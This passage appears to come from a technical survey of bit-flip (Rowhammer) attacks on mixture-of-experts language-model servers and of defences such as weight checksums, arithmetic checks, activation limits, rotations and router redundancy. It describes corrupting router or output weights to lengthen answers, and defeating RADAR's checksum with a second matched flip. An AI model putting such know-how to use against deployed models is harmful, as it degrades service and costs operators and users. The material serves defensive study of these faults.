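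Corrupting the page cache would be a different attack, on CPU memory, that would take effect only when the GPUs next load the model. It would normally affect only one machine. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment of 96 GPUs in 12 machines, each of which would have its own page cache unless the operator set up a shared source.

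Flipping bits in only some copies of the router could still do harm. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of an expert's output, and the system adds up the parts. If each GPU selects experts from its own router copy and one copy is wrong, the sum can combine parts of two different experts. This might damage the answer more than consistently using the wrong expert, but nobody has tested it.

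In expert parallelism, each GPU's copy of the router handles different requests, so an attacker satisfied with lengthening the answers of one customer in eight would need to corrupt only one copy in eight. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this setup.

So far, researchers have not successfully attacked the GPU models used in these large deployments. LMSYS used H100s and Zhang and colleagues used H200s, both of which have HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on the one HBM card it tested, an A100. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, is small enough for a single A6000, where it would normally have one copy of every router and every expert.

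## Detecting and correcting faults

An operator who can't prevent bit flips in GPU memory can still look for them or make the model less sensitive to them. ECC detects flips in hardware, but it misses some triple flips, and many operators leave it off. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to software checks because their routers are small (2.1 MB of Mixtral's 93 GB). But researchers designed most published protections for computation faults, and many of them can't detect a flip that stays in a stored weight.

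### Checksums on stored weights

A checksum is a short number computed from a block of weights while they are known to be correct. The software later recomputes it from the weights in memory, and a different result means a bit has changed. For example, the integer weights 5, 12, −3 and 7 add up to 21. If a bit flip turns 5 into −123, the sum becomes −107 and the check fails.

RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for every 512 weights, which adds about 0.05% to the size of an INT8 model. If a checksum doesn't match, RADAR disables all 512 weights it covers. Its designers timed it on image classifiers. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a version for language models and timed it on an H200, a data-centre GPU. This version slowed the reading of a 2,048-token prompt by 2% to 5%, but in the larger models it more than doubled the time to generate each later token.

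The check took roughly 40 milliseconds for Qwen2.5-7B both when reading a prompt and when generating a token, because it went through all the weights once per pass. Reading a long prompt takes 912 milliseconds, so the check adds little, but generating one token takes only 36 milliseconds, about as long as the check. These timings imply a checking speed of about 150 GB per second, far below the GPU's memory read speed.

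The table applies that speed to Mixtral in a 16-bit format. It also gives the time needed just to read the weights at 2 TB per second, which is the minimum time for any check.

| Part of Mixtral | Size | Reading only | At the measured checking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routers | 2.1 MB | 1 microsecond | 14 microseconds |
| One expert | 352 MB | 0.2 milliseconds | 2.3 milliseconds |
| Everything except the experts | 3.2 GB | 1.6 milliseconds | 21 milliseconds |
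| All weights | 93 GB | 47 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |

If the server takes 50 milliseconds per token, checking the routers before every token would add about 0.03% to that time, plus some time to start the check on the GPU. Checking all the weights that often would take too long and isn't necessary. Checking them once a minute would take about 1% of the server's time.

The case for checking only the routers is weaker than the sizes suggest, because the saving is small. The main benefit is faster detection. A check before every token catches a router fault almost at once, while a check every minute could leave the fault in use for 1,200 steps. An operator could easily run both checks.

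Checking only the routers would also miss faults in the attention layers, the embedding tables, the output matrix and any shared experts, all of which every token uses. BitHydra needed only two flips in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's output matrix, and a router check would have detected neither. For Mixtral, checking everything except the experts once a second would add about 2% overhead. Busy experts are also worth extra checks. The busiest experts, one from each of the 32 layers, total 11 GB, so checking them every ten seconds would add less than 1% overhead.

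RADAR's checksum is so short that it is easy to defeat. Liu and Chen got past it on all three models they tried by adding a second flip in the same group of weights, chosen so that the checksum still matched. A cryptographic hash is hundreds of bits long, which would make such a flip impractical to find, but it takes more computation. The reference values also need protection, because an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can rewrite anything in its memory. Keeping them in CPU memory helps, unless the attacker has also taken over the host.

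The response to a fault matters as much as detecting it. When Liu and Chen flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000, RADAR ruined the model in all 1,000 runs on each of four models. At that rate, about 70% of the groups contain a flip, so RADAR could disable much of the model. This is an extreme test, at about seven times the highest rate GPUThor achieved, but reloading clean weights is clearly the better response.

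### Checks on the arithmetic

Another kind of checksum tests a matrix multiplication instead of the weights. In the toy layer with four experts, the router scores for the token h = (1, 2) were 2.0, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to 3.3. Adding the router weights across the experts gives −0.3 for the token's first number and 1.8 for its second, and 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 1.8 is also 3.3. If the two totals differ, something went wrong in the multiplication.

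*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts this check to chips that run at low voltage to save energy and therefore make more arithmetic errors. Standard versions redo the multiplication after any error, which wastes energy because language models tolerate many small ones. ReaLM counts only errors above a certain size and recomputes when there are too many.

In a simulated chip design, the protection circuits added 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power use. At a reduced voltage, errors in one attention matrix of a 1.3-billion-weight model raised its perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it.

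Xie and colleagues assume that the memory delivers the correct weights. Suppose a flip has already changed expert 4's second router weight from 0.3 to 0.8, so the scores add up to 4.3. If the chip sums the weights as it reads them, the second sum is 2.3 instead of 1.8, the predicted total is also 4.3, and the check passes. The check catches the fault only if the software computed the sums before the flip and stored them.

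This check would add little computation to a router. It needs as many multiplications as scoring one more expert, which is 4,096 per layer in Mixtral, compared with about 350 million in the two experts that each token uses. It would also test the router every time a token passed through it. However, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the check has to allow a margin, and a shift smaller than that margin could still swap two closely ranked experts. The check has not been tested on routers.

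Attention is harder to check this way because a softmax sits between its matrix products. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) derives a single checksum for the whole operation. In a simulated chip, it detected 97% to 99% of single random flips, raised false alarms in 0.6% to 2.7% of cases, and increased energy use by less than 1.9%. The checksum takes the queries, keys and values as given, so it wouldn't detect a corrupted weight in the matrices that produce them.

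Huang and colleagues, who compared Phi-3.5-MoE with its dense relative, suggest checking only the multiplications that do not widen the token's vector, since errors there do more harm. In three dense models, these checks recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering about 31% of the matrix computation. They estimated the reduction in computation by counting operations, so the time saved on a real GPU is uncertain.

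The simplest check is to do the computation twice and compare the results. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues ran every operation twice while training language models, which slowed training by only 3% to 14%, partly because they used idle GPU time. For ordinary use, Huang and colleagues tried generating only the first token of the answer twice, which caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed that token by 3.37%. Neither method helps against Rowhammer, because both runs read the same corrupted weight and produce the same wrong result.

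### Limits on activation values

An exponent flip usually causes damage by producing an enormous number, so software can cut off any value outside the normal range. Earlier versions of this method learned the normal range from sample data, which took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU, depending on the model and task.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided this step in *FT2*. Several of them had also worked on the study that injected 13 million random faults. FT2 records the largest and smallest values in selected layers while the model generates the first token, widens that range somewhat, and limits later values to the wider range. It protects a layer only if there is no scaling step or activation function between that layer and the next matrix multiplication, because those steps tend to shrink bad values.

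Across seven models, three datasets and three kinds of random fault, FT2 reduced the rate of silently wrong answers by an average of 92.92% and added 3.42% to the running time. On one set of grade-school maths problems, with flips only in exponent bits, 0.19% of runs gave wrong answers with FT2, compared with 1.25% with the best earlier method. Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* reports that the recorded limits take up at most 512 bytes.

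These results are for one-time computation faults. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC protects the memory. A corrupted weight would already affect the computation of the first token, so FT2 would record the inflated values as normal and let them through afterwards. Limits learned in advance from a clean model would avoid this, but would require the profiling that FT2 was meant to remove.

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that no prompt token used would have no recorded limits when the router first selected it. A router fault mostly leads to ordinary values from the wrong experts, which no limit on size can detect. FT2 would probably also leave the router's scores unprotected, because a softmax follows them.

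To avoid enormous values, Huang and colleagues instead propose running the most sensitive matrix in each layer in INT8 and leaving the rest in FP16. This raised accuracy on the ARC science questions from 81.76% to 83.01% with faults, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% without them. The change raises overall accuracy on that test only if faults affect more than about 39% of answers, which is far more than would occur on any working server.

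### Rotated Robustness

Liu and Chen based their own method on a test in which they flipped random bits in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small dense model, at the same rate of 3 in 10,000. The undamaged model had a perplexity of about 25. With the flips, perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst trial.

The 5.2% failure rate is per trial, and each trial had about 200,000 flips. The researchers traced some of the failures and found that flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the damage. If each failure came from a single flip, about 180 of the model's 680 million weight bits would be this dangerous. This rough estimate explains why random faults rarely ruin a model, while an attacker who can find those bits needs to flip only one.

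The dangerous bits that were traced belonged to weights that multiply one unusually large number in the token's vector. That number reached about 6, while the others around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error grows in proportion to the input, so the same flip did about 30 times as much damage in those weights.

Rotated Robustness spreads the large number over many positions. In the simplest case, it replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with

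$$\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

so that (6, 0) becomes about (4.2, 4.2). After twelve rounds of such mixing over 4,096 positions, a single large number is 64 times smaller in each. The method applies the opposite rotation to the weights before the model runs, so the two cancel out and the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. The largest numbers get the most rounds, which saves time.

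| Test | Undefended | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, Qwen2.5-7B: ruined runs out of 1,000 | 34 | 0 |
| Targeted flips needed to push perplexity above 100 | 2 to 18 | 79, 99, and more than 100 in six models |
| Bits to change to recreate a known one-bit failure | 1 | 1,906 to 12,197 |

On an H200, the rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and token generation by 0.5% to 9.8%, and it increased storage by less than 0.6%. A rotation that other researchers designed for compressing models gave nearly the same protection in five of the eight models, so some compression methods may already provide part of this protection.

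Liu and Chen tested only dense models in INT8. In a mixture-of-experts model, all the experts in a layer receive the same vector, so one rotation could serve the router and every expert's first matrices. I expect less benefit in FP16 or BF16, because a weight inflated to more than a thousand does damage even when its input is ordinary. The method also does not cover the embedding tables, the normalisation weights or the scale factors of compressed weights.

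### Training a model to expect faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (October 2026), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang trained thousands of dense models, with 8 million to 930 million weights, while randomly dropping small blocks of numbers from the matrix products. This imitates a low-energy chip that detects its own arithmetic errors and discards the affected results.

Researchers measured how large an ordinary model on perfect hardware would have to be to match each model trained with faults. The ratio of the two sizes fell at first as the models grew, then began to rise. They take this as a sign that large models learn an efficient kind of error correction instead of keeping spare copies. Models trained without faults broke down when faults appeared, and beyond a certain fault rate, more training data made them worse.

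The trend may not continue, and testing it at 100 billion weights would take an estimated 100 million GPU-hours. Models trained with faults also need more training text than models trained without them to reach the same performance.

This differs considerably from Rowhammer, because the simulated hardware had already detected and removed each error, while a flipped weight is a valid number that the model keeps using. But the approach could complement weight checksums. If a check disabled a block of weights, a model that can work without that block could keep running, and the operator could reload it when traffic was low.

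### Random faults and informed attackers

Researchers have tested most of these defences only against random faults, and passing those tests doesn't show that a defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works. The table shows what they have tested.

| Defence | Random faults | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR's weight checksums | in stored weights | two flips got past it |
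| ReaLM | in arithmetic | not tested |
| FT2 | in arithmetic | not tested |
| Methods proposed by Huang and colleagues | mostly in arithmetic | not tested |
| Rotated Robustness | in stored weights | cost of recreating three known failures |
| Training with faults | dropped products | not tested |

In the last test of Rotated Robustness, recreating a known failure took thousands of bit changes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an informed attacker would look for a new weak point in the rotated model instead. Liu and Chen's targeted search comes closer to that, since they ran it afresh on the rotated weights. The search still ruined two of the smaller models within 100 flips, without using any knowledge of the rotation. They note that their figures don't set a minimum number of flips for every possible attack.

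### Protections particular to mixtures

The whole-model tests described so far all used dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, router faults changed the selection of experts in 78.6% of runs. The published paper labels those faults inconsistently, but according to Yang's slides, they were flips in stored weights. Protection for routers therefore has to check the weights as well as the arithmetic.

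The slides also label the faults in the comparison between that mixture and its dense counterpart as memory faults. A difference in fault type therefore can't explain why the mixture did worse on multiple choice while Phi-3.5-MoE did better than its dense relative.

Keeping a second copy of the routers would take little memory (2.1 MB for Mixtral), and any difference between the copies would reveal a fault. With a third copy, the software could correct the fault by using whichever value two of them share. Servers that spread experts over many GPUs often have a router copy on each already, so they would only need to compare them. An attacker would have to flip the same bit in most of the copies. But if all the copies came from one corrupted file in CPU memory, they would contain the same error and the comparison would miss it. Nobody seems to have tested this defense on a language model.

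Checking an expert whenever the software loads or moves it would catch corruption in the CPU copy and stop a load balancer from spreading a corrupted expert. At the measured checking speed, checking one Mixtral expert would take 2.3 milliseconds. Moving it to the GPU over a 32 GB per second link takes about 11 milliseconds, so the check would add roughly a fifth to the transfer time. The check would help the busiest experts least, because the software rarely reloads them. This approach is untested, although the checksum is the same as in a dense model.

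Operators could also watch for symptoms of a bit flip, such as a change in how many tokens each expert receives, which load balancers already count. An inflated router weight in Mixtral might raise one expert's activation frequency from 25% to 50%. Over 400 tokens, chance alone would move that frequency by about 2 points if the tokens were independent, so the change would stand out quickly.

An expert that runs only at the end of answers is harder to monitor. If answers average 300 tokens, its normal frequency is about 0.3%, and the operator would need around 3,000 tokens to be confident that it had stopped running. A bigger problem is that expert frequencies also change when users switch from chat to code, so a sensitive alarm would often go off without a fault. I know of no measurements of this false alarm rate.

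Attacks like BitHydra and Groundhog make answers longer, so answer length gives a clearer signal of them. If 2% of answers normally reach the length limit and suddenly 70% do, ten answers are enough to notice. Checking length would not detect attacks that make answers wrong but not longer, or most random faults.

A cap on answer length limits the cost of such an attack but leaves the flipped bit in place. At the prices quoted for BitHydra, a request with a 100-token prompt cost 37 times as much when the answer grew from three tokens to 1,024. With a 64-token cap, it would cost about $0.0036, still three times the normal price.

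In one test in the Groundhog study, about 70% of answers reached the length limit regardless of where it was set. Lowering the limit reduced the computation needed for each of these answers, but it would also cut off any legitimate answer that needed to be longer.
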